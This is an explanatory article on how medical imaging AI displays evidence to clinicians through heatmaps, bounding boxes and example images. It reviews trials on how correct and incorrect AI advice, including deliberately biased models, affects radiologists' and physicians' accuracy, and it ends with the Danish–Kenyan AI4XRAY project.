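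In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts' regions strongly matched the heatmap in 74.7% of cases, and experts reported more trust after seeing the heatmap in 86.7% of evaluations. The researchers caution that such agreement makes a heatmap plausible but does not prove that it reflects how the network reached its answer. Some of the added trust may therefore rest on heatmaps that look right but do not show what the network relied on.

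### A breast-imaging team that rejected the box

A team at Duke University tried to avoid this problem by building a model whose explanation is part of its calculation. The Interpretable AI Algorithm for Breast Lesions (IAIA-BL) compares parts of a mammogram with parts of stored examples to classify the edge of a mass and predict whether the mass is cancerous. Its explanation takes the form "this part of the image looks like that part of an earlier case", and the similarity scores behind that explanation determine the prediction.

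In breast imaging, a smooth, well-defined edge on a mass is usually reassuring, a blurred edge is more worrying, and a spiculated edge, with spikes running into the surrounding tissue, is a strong sign of cancer. The same mass may be smooth on one side and spiculated on the other. In one example in *IAIA-BL* (2021), the model wrongly classified a spiculated mass as smooth, and the explanation highlighted only the smooth part at the top, missing the spikes at the bottom. A radiologist could work out from that highlight what had gone wrong.

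*A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists*, by Ou, Barnett and colleagues, describes how the team displayed these explanations. They tried three versions, from most to least information: a heatmap, a semi-transparent cover that shows the top 5% of the heatmap's pixels, and a bounding box. They chose the cover because the heatmap had too much information for a radiologist to take in quickly, and the box had too little to be useful in a clinic, since it "would include too much of the lesion".

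To illustrate their point, suppose a mass is a circle 100 pixels across and the model's evidence is a strip 10 pixels wide along the upper half of its edge. The strip covers about 1,570 pixels, but the smallest box that holds it is 110 by 55, or 6,050 pixels. About three-quarters of the box isn't evidence, and the box covers almost the whole upper half of the mass. If the evidence ran all the way round the edge, the box would surround the whole mass, and a radiologist couldn't tell from it that the evidence was at the edge.

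The team did use a bounding box elsewhere on the screen, to mark the mass on the full mammogram, which appears next to an enlarged crop. There the box only needs to show where to look. Below these images, a panel shows the predicted edge type and the model's confidence. Two buttons open the comparison cases, one with the coloured overlay and one without, so radiologists can choose how much to see. The designers also replaced raw similarity scores with "high", "medium" and "low".

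The radiologists Fides Schwartz and Lars Grimm co-authored the paper, and Grimm had also labelled the edge and shape of every mass in the data. Mitra, Barnett and Rudin (2023) thank Grimm for expertise and advice in *A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists*, a poster with the same title as the paper. The two radiologists were therefore embedded clinicians, or close to it. But neither the paper nor the poster records which clinician objected to the box, or any test in which radiologists read the same cases with all three displays.

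The team ran a small trial of the finished interface on 75 patients, with three readers: a radiologist, a medical physicist and a computer science student. All three felt more confident with the AI when it was right. The student's estimates of malignancy improved whether the AI was right or wrong, while the physicist's got worse when it was wrong. The radiologist rarely changed an estimate.

This is very weak evidence for the interface. All three readers were co-authors, and the student was Alina Jade Barnett, first author on the paper that introduced the model. Ou and colleagues write that no general conclusions are possible, although their abstract reports gains in confidence and accuracy. The radiologist's indifference may have been sensible, because the model had an AUC of 0.84 for malignancy on its 75 test cases, against 0.91 for radiologists' own estimates.

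The trial was more useful for finding faults in the model. Readers noticed that it sometimes highlighted a whole mass when it should have highlighted only the edge, and that it gave low similarity scores to cases that looked very much alike. In some cases its two comparison images came from the same mammogram. When both comparisons used the same stored example, Mitra and colleagues fixed the fault by substituting the next most similar one. Readers could notice these faults, which a box with a percentage would have hidden, because the screen displayed the comparisons.

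Both accounts promised a larger reader study. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, later tested the model, though not the interface, on 265 women from two outside sources. The model was worse at classifying the edges of masses in these women than in Duke's own patients, but its highlights still fell on relevant parts of the mass. A radiologist could therefore see a highlight in the right place with the wrong word beside it.

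### Products that toned down the heatmap

PathologyWatch went further than the Duke team. Its software divides a slide into small patches and scores each one, so it could easily have shown a coloured map. According to Requa and colleagues, the company removed all patch and heatmap displays on the advice of skin pathologists, who didn't want anything covering the tissue. Instead, the software draws a plain circle around the area it used for its prediction. It also hides its result until the pathologist opens a menu.

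Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* made a similar request, for heatmaps that they could switch on and off over the original image. Like them, the pathologists wanted a clear view of the evidence, and a circle gives them that. Requa and colleagues don't report whether pathologists were more accurate with the circle. Their results, such as a sensitivity of 98.9% for lesions of the pigment-producing cells, including melanoma, describe the AI working alone. PathologyWatch funded the work, and the company's employees and shareholders wrote much of it.

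The Korean company Lunit kept the heatmap but changed its appearance. Version 2 of its chest X-ray software put a colour heatmap over three types of finding and gave one score for the whole image. Version 3 covers nine types, with a greyscale heatmap and a label and score for each. A hospital near Seoul switched versions in March 2021 and surveyed its doctors that July. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* reports that more than 80% of both radiologists and other clinicians preferred version 3 overall.

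Only 13 radiologists answered, and nine of them chose greyscale, so the evidence for their preference is limited. Radiologists also consulted the AI more often, on about 83% of the chest X-rays they looked at, compared with about 46% for other clinicians. They may dislike a bright patch over the image because they spend the day searching for subtle shades of grey, but the survey didn't ask doctors to explain their choice.

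Almost 70% of all the doctors said they mainly used the location the AI gave for the finding, while a quarter mainly used the score for each lesion. That is a good argument for showing some kind of mark, but it doesn't settle which kind, and heatmaps remain common in products. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, a 2026 review of approved pathology software, describes heatmaps in a prostate cancer tool, coloured outlines in another product and boxes around single cells.

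### Which mark helps doctors more?

In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, bounding boxes got higher average ratings out of 5 than heatmaps on all four questions. Heatmaps also scored lower than no explanation on three of them.

| Display | Understandability | Completeness | Speed | Applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
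| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

Participants accepted about half of the deliberately false diagnoses across the displays, and the heatmap led to the most false answers. Wagner and Schlippe conclude that heatmaps slow diagnosis down, but they base this on speed ratings rather than measured times. They also write that the box scored 18.68% higher for understandability than no explanation, but their own averages give a difference of about 13%.

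Several features of the survey weaken the comparison. Only 12% of the participants, about four people, worked in radiology, and 15% were still medical students. Most had little or no experience of AI-based diagnosis. The sample images in the paper show a heatmap for atelectasis and a box for pneumothorax, so the displays differ in disease as well as in form. A radiologist who regularly uses heatmaps might have rated them more highly. Still, many doctors who use the software in emergency departments resemble these participants, so a display that confuses them is a problem.

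Performance data instead favor heatmaps. The study by Hong and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, though it traced the edge of each finding instead of drawing a box around it. Trainees' sensitivity was slightly higher with heatmaps than with outlines, and highest with both, but only the difference between outlines alone and the combined display was statistically significant. When the researchers counted individual abnormalities instead of whole X-rays, readers did find more with heatmaps (66.8%) than with outlines (63.9%).

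Hong and colleagues suggest that the colour drew the trainees' attention to the abnormalities. They add that a reader might dismiss a pale blue patch over a real but subtle finding, because red meant high confidence in their software and blue meant low. An outline with a small number beside it doesn't make low-confidence findings look less important in the same way. This might be why the two together did best, although the study had too few readers to confirm it.

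These heatmaps also differed from Grad-CAM in what the colours meant. Hong's appeared only over abnormalities that the software had detected, and the colour showed its confidence. Wagner and Schlippe's coloured the features that had contributed to the model's classification. So trainee radiologists could benefit from the first kind while a mixed group of doctors struggles with the second. The two studies may disagree partly because "heatmap" refers to a different kind of display in each.

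Other experiments support the heatmap too. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) randomly assigned radiologists to AI advice with or without a heatmap and asked them whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Those who saw heatmaps performed better. The heatmap appeared beside the enlarged X-ray, so it didn't cover the original, and the radiologists had 35 minutes, or 42 seconds per image. Tang's readers, who did not clearly benefit from an overlay, had 25 seconds per image.

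The lung CT study mentioned earlier found a bigger gain. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% while reading time fell by about 25%. This comparison is unreliable because every radiologist saw the images without heatmaps first, so the second reading also benefited from familiarity, which makes reading faster. Randomising the order, as Hong and colleagues did, would have shown how much of the gain came from Grad-CAM.

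Doctors' opinions of heatmaps are also mixed. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, twenty participants rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at 3 or more out of 5 and six rated it lower. The researchers counted a 3 as positive, which is generous, since 3 is the midpoint. Some of the six worried that the heatmap would bias them. Boxes don't remove that risk, since physicians in the experiment covered by AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* followed AI advice more readily when it came with boxes.

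### What a box leaves out

A box works best for a compact finding with a clear edge, such as a single lung nodule. Much of what radiologists look for has neither quality. In pulmonary oedema, fluid spreads through both lungs, so a box around it would enclose most of the chest. The radiologist would learn no more from it than from the word "oedema". A heatmap could at least show whether the lower parts of the lungs influenced the model's prediction more than the upper parts, if it were accurate enough to trust.

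A bounding box also cannot show whether the disease ends at its sides or fades out over several centimetres. The Duke team needed to show this because a blurred edge is part of the diagnosis. An outline has the same weakness, since the software must draw a single line where two radiologists might draw different ones.

Boxes also fit thin or slanting objects badly. A tube 100 mm long and 3 mm wide that crosses the image at 45 degrees has an area of 300 square millimetres, but its box is over 70 mm on each side and has an area of about 5,000, so the tube fills about 6% of the box. The pocket of air in a pneumothorax is often a thin crescent along the chest wall, so a box around it contains mostly lung.

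When disease appears in several places, the number of boxes depends on how the software makes them. A detection model can draw a box around each of four nodules. The Grad-CAM method keeps only the largest connected patch, so it would draw one box and leave out the other three nodules. A reader who sees one box could reasonably think there is only one nodule.

Some predictions don't correspond to an object that a box could outline. The pathology review includes MSIntuit, a European-approved tool that predicts from an ordinary slide whether a bowel tumour has microsatellite instability, a genetic fault that affects the choice of treatment. It scores small tiles across the slide and displays the most predictive ones as a heatmap. Many of these tiles lay outside the tumour, so a box around the tumour would have looked correct to a pathologist but left out much of the tissue behind the prediction.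 Mucus was one of the features the software associated with the fault, but it also caused false positives.

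## What a bounding box does when the AI is wrong

Software that draws bounding boxes can be wrong in several ways, and each looks different to the radiologist. If it mistakes a nipple shadow for a nodule, it draws a box around healthy tissue. If it misses a nodule, it draws no box, and the X-ray looks exactly like one the software has correctly cleared. It can also make both errors at once, missing a nodule and drawing a box around a rib.

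Experiments consistently show that doctors make more mistakes when the AI's advice is wrong. It is much less certain whether bounding boxes make this better or worse. Researchers at Brown University concluded that boxes reduce the effect of wrong advice, while researchers who ran a larger trial warned that boxes can make doctors trust the AI too quickly, but both conclusions are less certain than they sound.

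### A sham AI at Brown University

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and CT had shown no nodule or mass in the other half.

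Atalay, a chest radiologist, chose the "AI result" for each X-ray, so no working AI was involved and the team controlled exactly where the results would be wrong. They were right for 78 X-rays, but labelled 8 healthy patients abnormal and 4 cancers normal. The radiologists believed they were evaluating several AI programs, each with an AUC above 0.85. The sham results had an AUC of 0.87.

The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and an experimenter on a video call read it aloud. In one of these sessions, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would not be saved. In the last session, the results stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had partly guessed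 the purpose of the experiment, and analysed the other five.

| Session | Misses on the 4 cancers labelled normal | False positives on the 8 healthy patients labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI, result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI, result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI, result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The best-supported finding is that wrong advice does harm. Misses rose significantly in all three sessions with AI. The session without AI always came first, but practice can't explain the increase, because seeing the same X-rays again should make a radiologist better. The abstract slightly overstates the result by calling every increase significant, since the rise in false positives with boxes fell just short of the usual cutoff for significance (P = 0.052).

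Radiologists ordered a scan for about half of these eight healthy patients even without AI. They believed every patient was a smoker between 55 and 75, which may have made them cautious. An unnecessary CT scan is a much smaller mistake than a missed cancer, so the column of misses matters more.

Deleting the AI's result seemed to help a little. When radiologists thought the result would not be kept on file, false positives were 5.5 percentage points lower (P = 0.03) and misses were 6.3 points lower, though the drop in misses was not significant (P = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are reluctant to overrule an AI when a record of the disagreement could be used in a lawsuit. Their explanation is plausible, but five radiologists reading eight X-rays make only 40 readings, so the drop in false positives amounts to about two readings. The effect might be larger with real patients,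 since nobody can sue a radiologist over an experiment.

### Did the boxes protect anyone?

Bernstein and colleagues also concluded that boxes reduce the harm from incorrect AI. Their main evidence is that misses fell from 33.0% without boxes to 20.7% with them (P = 0.04). But those percentages come from four X-rays with cancer that were labeled "Normal", and a box appeared only when the label was "Abnormal". Each radiologist therefore saw and heard the same thing for these four X-rays in both sessions.

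If boxes helped, they must have helped indirectly. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists some searching and left them more attention for the X-rays without boxes.

The order of the sessions is a simpler explanation. The session with boxes always came last, so that the boxes would not give away where the cancers were in the other sessions. By then the radiologists were reading the X-rays for the fourth time and had already spent two sessions with an AI that sometimes called a visible cancer normal. The sessions were almost four months apart on average, so the radiologists probably didn't remember many individual X-rays, but they could have become better at the task or more suspicious of the AI. The order of the other two AI sessions varied between radiologists, so the comparison between keeping and deleting the results is fairer.

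The sample is also tiny, since four cancers read by five radiologists make 20 readings. The miss rates come from a statistical model, so they don't match whole readings, but 33.0% is six or seven misses and 20.7% is about four. Changing two or three answers would have erased the difference.

A box could help radiologists dismiss false positives. A radiologist who sees a box around two overlapping ribs can check that spot, whereas the word "Abnormal" doesn't show what to check. But the fall from 86.0% to 80.5% was not significant (P = 0.19), and the radiologists still ordered scans for far more of these healthy patients than they had without AI. Boxes were more clearly useful when the AI was right, as the radiologists then caught more cancers with boxes than without them, but that comparison has the same problem with the order of the sessions.

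Bernstein and colleagues argue that their experiment probably understated the harm, partly because they placed the AI's errors on X-rays that radiologists would usually read correctly. I think this choice could also have exaggerated the harm, because radiologists who miss only 2.7% of cancers on their own can do much worse with the AI but hardly any better. Real software is more likely to miss faint cancers, which radiologists often miss too.

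A mammography study suggests that AI errors still greatly reduce readers' accuracy in harder cases. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 mammograms, with 14 false negatives and 14 false positives from the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which appears to cover the same study, reports that readers' median sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, so an AI can draw doctors' attention away from a cancer without marking anything.

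### Where radiologists look

Bernstein and colleagues didn't record where their radiologists looked, so they couldn't test their idea that boxes save effort. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with boxes and once without. The researchers placed the boxes to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists those figures.

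A single nodule or mass was present on 120 of the X-rays. The box was in the right place on 96 of these, missing on 12, and in the wrong place on 12. Of the 60 X-rays without a nodule, 12 had a false box, which a radiologist had drawn around something that people often mistake for a nodule.

When the box was correct, the radiologists' eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. They also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer per reading, which doesn't fit the idea that boxes save effort. But the session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra time may have come from unfamiliarity with the images and the equipment. Matsumoto and colleagues also point to a mammography study in which readers using AI looked longer at the lesions but covered less of the breast.

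The eye-movement analysis covers only the X-rays with correct boxes, but the accuracy figures cover all 180 and show how differently the three radiologists used the boxes. The table gives the number of correct readings, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Reader | AI right (144), no boxes | AI right (144), boxes | AI wrong (36), no boxes | AI wrong (36), boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 112 | 115 | 26 | 28 |
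| Radiologist 2 | 110 | 142 | 23 | 4 |
| Radiologist 3 | 107 | 124 | 23 | 23 |

Radiologist 2 almost always followed the boxes. On the 12 X-rays with a misplaced box, they found eight of the nodules when reading without boxes and none when reading with them. Their overall score still rose from 133 to 146 out of 180. The other two radiologists also improved overall, but they did not get worse on the X-rays where the AI was wrong.

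An appendix to the 2025 version of the paper by Matsumoto and colleagues gives reading times for the other X-rays. Its headings for the two sessions seem to be swapped, because the times match the main results only when the headings are reversed. After that correction, radiologist 2 typically spent 16.8 seconds on a healthy X-ray in the session without boxes, and 4.1 seconds in the session with boxes when the software had correctly left the X-ray unmarked. The radiologist may have treated a missing box as a reason to move on. However, the same radiologist spent longer on X-rays with nodules the software had missed when boxes were in use, which doesn't fit that explanation, though only eight of those X-rays had usable recordings.

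### Boxes against example images

A larger trial, published in *Radiology* in 2024, used a fictional AI assistant called ChestAId to compare two kinds of explanation. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes both. A local explanation concerns one prediction, for instance by marking the parts of the patient's X-ray that mattered most to it. A global explanation concerns how the AI reaches its diagnoses in general.

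In the trial, the local explanation was a bounding box. The global explanation was a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had diagnosed, shown beside the patient's own. This stretches the meaning of "global", because the example depends on one patient's diagnosis, but unlike a box, it doesn't point to anything on that patient's X-ray.

Of the 220 physicians, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each physician read eight cases with one kind of explanation. They looked at the X-ray first and then at the AI's advice, which they could accept, edit or reject. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Three radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the example images.

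| | Box | Example image | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% | Yes |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | No |

When the AI was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either display. With boxes, 45 of 191 answers were correct, compared with 62 of 238 with example images, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. If each answer is treated as independent, the plausible effect of boxes relative to example images ranges from lowering accuracy by about 11 points to raising it by about 6. So we can't tell from this trial whether boxes make wrong advice more dangerous than example images do.

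The warning about trust rests on a different measure, "simple trust," which the researchers calculated from how quickly a physician agreed or disagreed with the AI. Physicians scored significantly higher with boxes, even when the advice was wrong. They also spent less time on the advice, 19 or 20 seconds instead of about 23. But they accepted wrong advice about as often with either display, so the higher score probably reflects faster decisions more than additional mistakes. Quick agreement with a wrong diagnosis is still a bad sign, because it suggests the physician didn't use the box to check it.

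Even if the 2.5-point loss is real, it is small compared with the gain of 7.5 points when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong in a fraction $e$ of cases, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses than example images as long as

$$7.5(1-e) > 2.5e$$

which is true whenever the AI is wrong less than 75% of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. It also can't show whether boxes are better than plain advice, since every physician in the trial saw one explanation or the other.

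The effect of boxes also seemed to depend on the case. When the AI diagnosed pneumonia in a healthy patient, 6 of the 28 physicians who saw a box got the case right, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw an example image. When the AI mistook another patient's rib fracture for a lung nodule, 6 of 27 physicians got it right with a box and 2 of 31 with an example image. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but a box near a real fracture could help a doctor notice it, while a box on healthy lung has no real abnormality to point out.

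When the AI was right, boxes helped radiologists only if its stated confidence was low, and helped other physicians only if it was high. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence persuaded the non-radiologists, while radiologists distrusted example images shown with low confidence. The three radiologists who drew the boxes made them tighter in the high-confidence cases, so the results may reflect box tightness as well as stated confidence.

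The physicians rated usefulness and their own confidence similarly with either explanation. If the researchers had asked only which explanation was more helpful, they would have missed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy.

### Advice that was always right

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared advice with a mark on the image to the same advice without one, a comparison that ChestAId lacked. The marks were arrows, not boxes. The participants, 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with written findings and a diagnosis. Four of the X-rays also had arrows.

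Non-radiologists were 5.7 percentage points more accurate with arrows (P = 0.042), and radiologists were 3.4 points more accurate (P = 0.12). Only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove they benefit more, because the two gains are similar and the radiologists were already close to maximum accuracy. The analysis also left out two of the eight cases, one because the patient was healthy and there was nothing to mark, and the other because a technical fault removed the arrows.

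The AI's advice was correct in every case, and the researchers counted physicians as accurate when they agreed with it. Someone who accepted every diagnosis without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped doctors see the disease, or they may only have made the advice more convincing. The experiment can't show which, and only the first would help when the AI is wrong.

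Gaube and colleagues chose this design because, with only eight cases, an obvious error might have led participants to dismiss the adviser altogether. They also expect that the same doctors would have accepted wrong advice, because participants in their previous experiment often did. Their trial and the later ChestAId trial both took X-rays from that previous experiment, so the two are not fully independent evidence that marks help when the advice is right.

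Gaube and colleagues also varied the stated source of the advice, attributing it to an AI model for some doctors and to an experienced radiologist called Dr. S. Johnson for others. Radiologists were slightly more confident in their diagnosis when they thought the advice came from an AI, but they were not significantly more accurate. The arrows made little difference to anyone's confidence.

### Heatmaps that showed the wrong reason

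A heatmap, unlike a box, can sometimes reveal that the AI relied on the wrong thing, such as a chest drain. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians would notice.

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). They used symptoms, test results and chest X-rays to diagnose hospital patients who had acute respiratory failure. For each patient, an AI rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Of these clinicians, 226 saw heatmaps and 231 did not (The Hospitalist).

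Some models were deliberately biased. One gave a high pneumonia score to any patient aged 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. According to the University of Michigan, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heatmap clearly marked areas outside the lungs.

| | Clinicians' accuracy |
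|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with heatmap | 63.9% |

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and that heatmaps recovered about 2 of them. Healthcare Dive reports that this recovery was not significant. The heatmaps may still have helped slightly, but they did not undo most of the harm.

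AuntMinnie also reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. To benefit from the heatmap, they had to understand that the colour showed what had influenced the model, realise that bone density was the wrong thing to use, and discard the model's score. A radiologist who knows about this kind of error might do all three more often.

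A smaller study had the opposite result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers had moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category on a scale of suspicion. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice before making their own decision, they followed the altered recommendations in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

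This is a large difference, and specialists in breast imaging might well judge heatmaps better than general hospital staff. But the heatmaps came last, as the boxes had at Brown, so the radiologists may have become more wary of the AI by then. The errors were also artificial. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, they would not have matched the altered recommendations, and the mismatch would have given the radiologists a clue that is absent when the model itself is wrong. Jabbour's biased models were more realistic in this respect, because the same calculation produced both the heatmap and the wrong diagnosis.

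Few studies in this area are rigorous enough to settle such disagreements. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

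### How far the results agree

Wrong advice did harm in every experiment that compared it with unaided reading, whether the advice was a word, a box or a heatmap. It can do great harm even without a mark on the image. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category of suspicion. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

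Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated scans with a false AI mark as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the mark. These groups were small, and the mammography results suggest that experience is not a reliable defence.

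Most of the experiments also found that marking the right place helps when the AI is right. The exception is the Melbourne study of Annalise's display, where an overlay and score gave no clear benefit over reading without AI.

The experiments disagree about whether a mark makes wrong advice more harmful, partly because they compared different things. Bernstein and colleagues compared boxes with the word "Abnormal", the ChestAId team compared them with example images, and Matsumoto and colleagues compared them with no AI. A box could be safer than the word alone and still be worse than no AI. Of the three, only Bernstein and colleagues tested what happens when a box is added to the same wrong advice, which is what a designer most needs to know.

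That experiment was far too small to answer the question. If boxes really reduce misses from 33.0% to 20.7%, a comparison between two separate groups would need about 200 readings per display of cancers the AI missed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Brown had 20. With 20 radiologists, 200 readings would mean ten of these cancers each. Comparing each radiologist with themselves would require fewer readings, if half of them saw the boxes first. Researchers would also need to count false boxes and misplaced boxes separately, because radiologist 2 in the eye-tracking study found none of the nodules when the box was in the wrong place.

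## One chest X-ray tool designed for Denmark and Kenya

In the bounding-box experiments, every radiologist in a group saw the same display with the same settings. Researchers in Copenhagen instead built a chest X-ray tool with adjustable settings and asked radiologists in Denmark and Kenya how they would set it up for their own work. Their answers depended more on the type of clinic, the patient and the radiologist's experience than on the country.

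The AI4XRAY project brought together the University of Copenhagen's computer science department, the hospital Rigshospitalet and Unumed, a Copenhagen startup that supplies hospital management systems, mainly in Kenya and Indonesia. Innovation Fund Denmark paid DKK 13.8 million of the DKK 18.9 million budget, according to the university's announcement, *New AI system will detect critical heart and lung diseases faster*. The partners wanted the AI to move critical X-rays up the queue, so that radiologists would read them within hours instead of days, and to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis. Sune Darkner, a computer scientist on the project, expected the AI to improve readings by 5–10%.

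The choice of countries was partly commercial. Denmark supplied the funding, the hospital and the old X-rays for training the AI, while Unumed had its strongest business in Kenya, according to *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI* (Zając, 2024), a PhD thesis written within the project. Denmark has one radiologist for about 12,000 people and Kenya has one for about 265,000.

Radiologists from Rigshospitalet belonged to the project group as embedded clinicians and influenced the tool well before there was a screen to discuss. *Effective Machine Learning Techniques for Non-English Radiology Report Classification* (Schiavone, Pehrson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Danish radiologists drew up a hierarchy of 49 labels for X-ray reports to match their own diagnostic terms, and made the final decision on each label.

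### What radiologists found hard

Before designing the display, Zając, Andersen and colleagues spent 67 hours observing 18 radiologists and 4 radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) at four sites in Denmark and five in Kenya (*Towards Clinically Useful AI*, 2025). When a radiologist ran into a problem, the researchers asked how AI could help at that moment.

A Danish and a Kenyan general hospital worked more alike than a general hospital and an imaging clinic in the same country, though the researchers had expected large differences between the countries. Thirteen of the radiologists had tried AI, but only one, a self-described technology enthusiast, used it daily. One hospital had a mouse pad advertising an AI product it didn't use.

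| What radiologists found hard | What they wanted from AI |
|---|---|
| More X-rays than they could report in a day | Separate the normal X-rays from the abnormal ones and share them out by seniority |
| Choosing which X-ray to read next | Flag emergencies, above all pneumothorax |
| Findings that could be several things | A second opinion on subtle or doubtful findings |
| Looking up earlier X-rays and measuring by hand | Measure the heart and compare the new X-ray with old ones |
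| Putting the right information in the report | Check the finished report against the image for anything missed |

Only the third request is for the kind of help most diagnostic AI offers. The others are about managing the queue, measuring, comparing with earlier X-rays and writing the report, and a better heatmap wouldn't help with them. One large Kenyan hospital already had an urgency label in its software, but staff marked every X-ray urgent, so radiologists ignored it. A radiologist in a Danish clinic called old X-rays "gold" because a spot that hasn't changed in five years is probably not cancer.

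A Kenyan radiologist who reports for remote clinics also had to consider how readers would interpret the word "pneumonia." Some of those clinics have no doctor, and if the report mentions pneumonia, staff will give a child antibiotics whether or not the child has symptoms. The radiologist said, "The doctor from Nairobi says pneumonia, so it's pneumonia." A report drafted by AI would raise the same problem, and the AI would have no information about who was going to read it.

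The team couldn't build everything on this list. The project plan had fixed the type and amount of data before the observations began, which limited what the AI could learn to do.

### Thirteen radiologists and three prototypes

For *It depends* (2024), Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues then held 19 sessions with 13 radiologists, nine senior and four junior, at five sites in Kenya and two in Denmark. They recruited this small clinical network by email and through project members' contacts. The researchers showed the first prototype, a proof of concept, alongside mock-ups of the interface. The second and third were web applications that imitated a hospital's X-ray viewer and ran the project's AI on real, anonymised X-rays. Radiologists picked an X-ray from the queue, read it without AI and with it, and then adjusted the settings.

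The researchers analysed what the radiologists said, not how accurately they read X-rays. All seven Kenyan radiologists saw the first prototype, but only two returned for the third, while the Danish radiologists saw only the later versions. So the evidence about using the working tool comes mostly from Denmark.

The researchers concluded that four things need to be set locally, the first being what the AI does. A senior radiologist at a busy Kenyan specialist hospital wanted it to sort the queue, because the last of 100 X-rays might be the emergency. With only five to report, the order would hardly matter. A senior radiologist from a Danish imaging clinic worried more about a tumour that both readers missed and that nobody would look at again until the patient came back, perhaps two years later. That clinic needed a second opinion more than a sorted queue.

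Hospital managers may want something different. A radiologist at a large Kenyan hospital said private hospitals face more lawsuits than public ones, and expected management to insist that the AI flag everything, even though this would irritate some radiologists.

The sites also needed the AI to cover different findings. X-rays at private clinics are mostly normal, and pneumonia is the usual abnormality. A trauma centre sees far more collapsed lungs. The prototype had a switch for each finding, which lets each site choose but doesn't deal with differences between patients at the same site. Suppose the man with the pneumothorax has a second X-ray two days after his chest drain goes in. The AI correctly reports the remaining air and moves him up the queue, although his doctors already know about it and it is shrinking. A Danish radiologist complained about this when the prototype, which couldn't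 use earlier X-rays, correctly found a pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung in a patient who was improving on all three. Switching off pneumothorax for the whole hospital would stop such alarms, but the AI would also stop reporting new ones in other patients. Zając and colleagues therefore recommend combining the AI's findings with clinical information about the patient.

### The same threshold in two clinics

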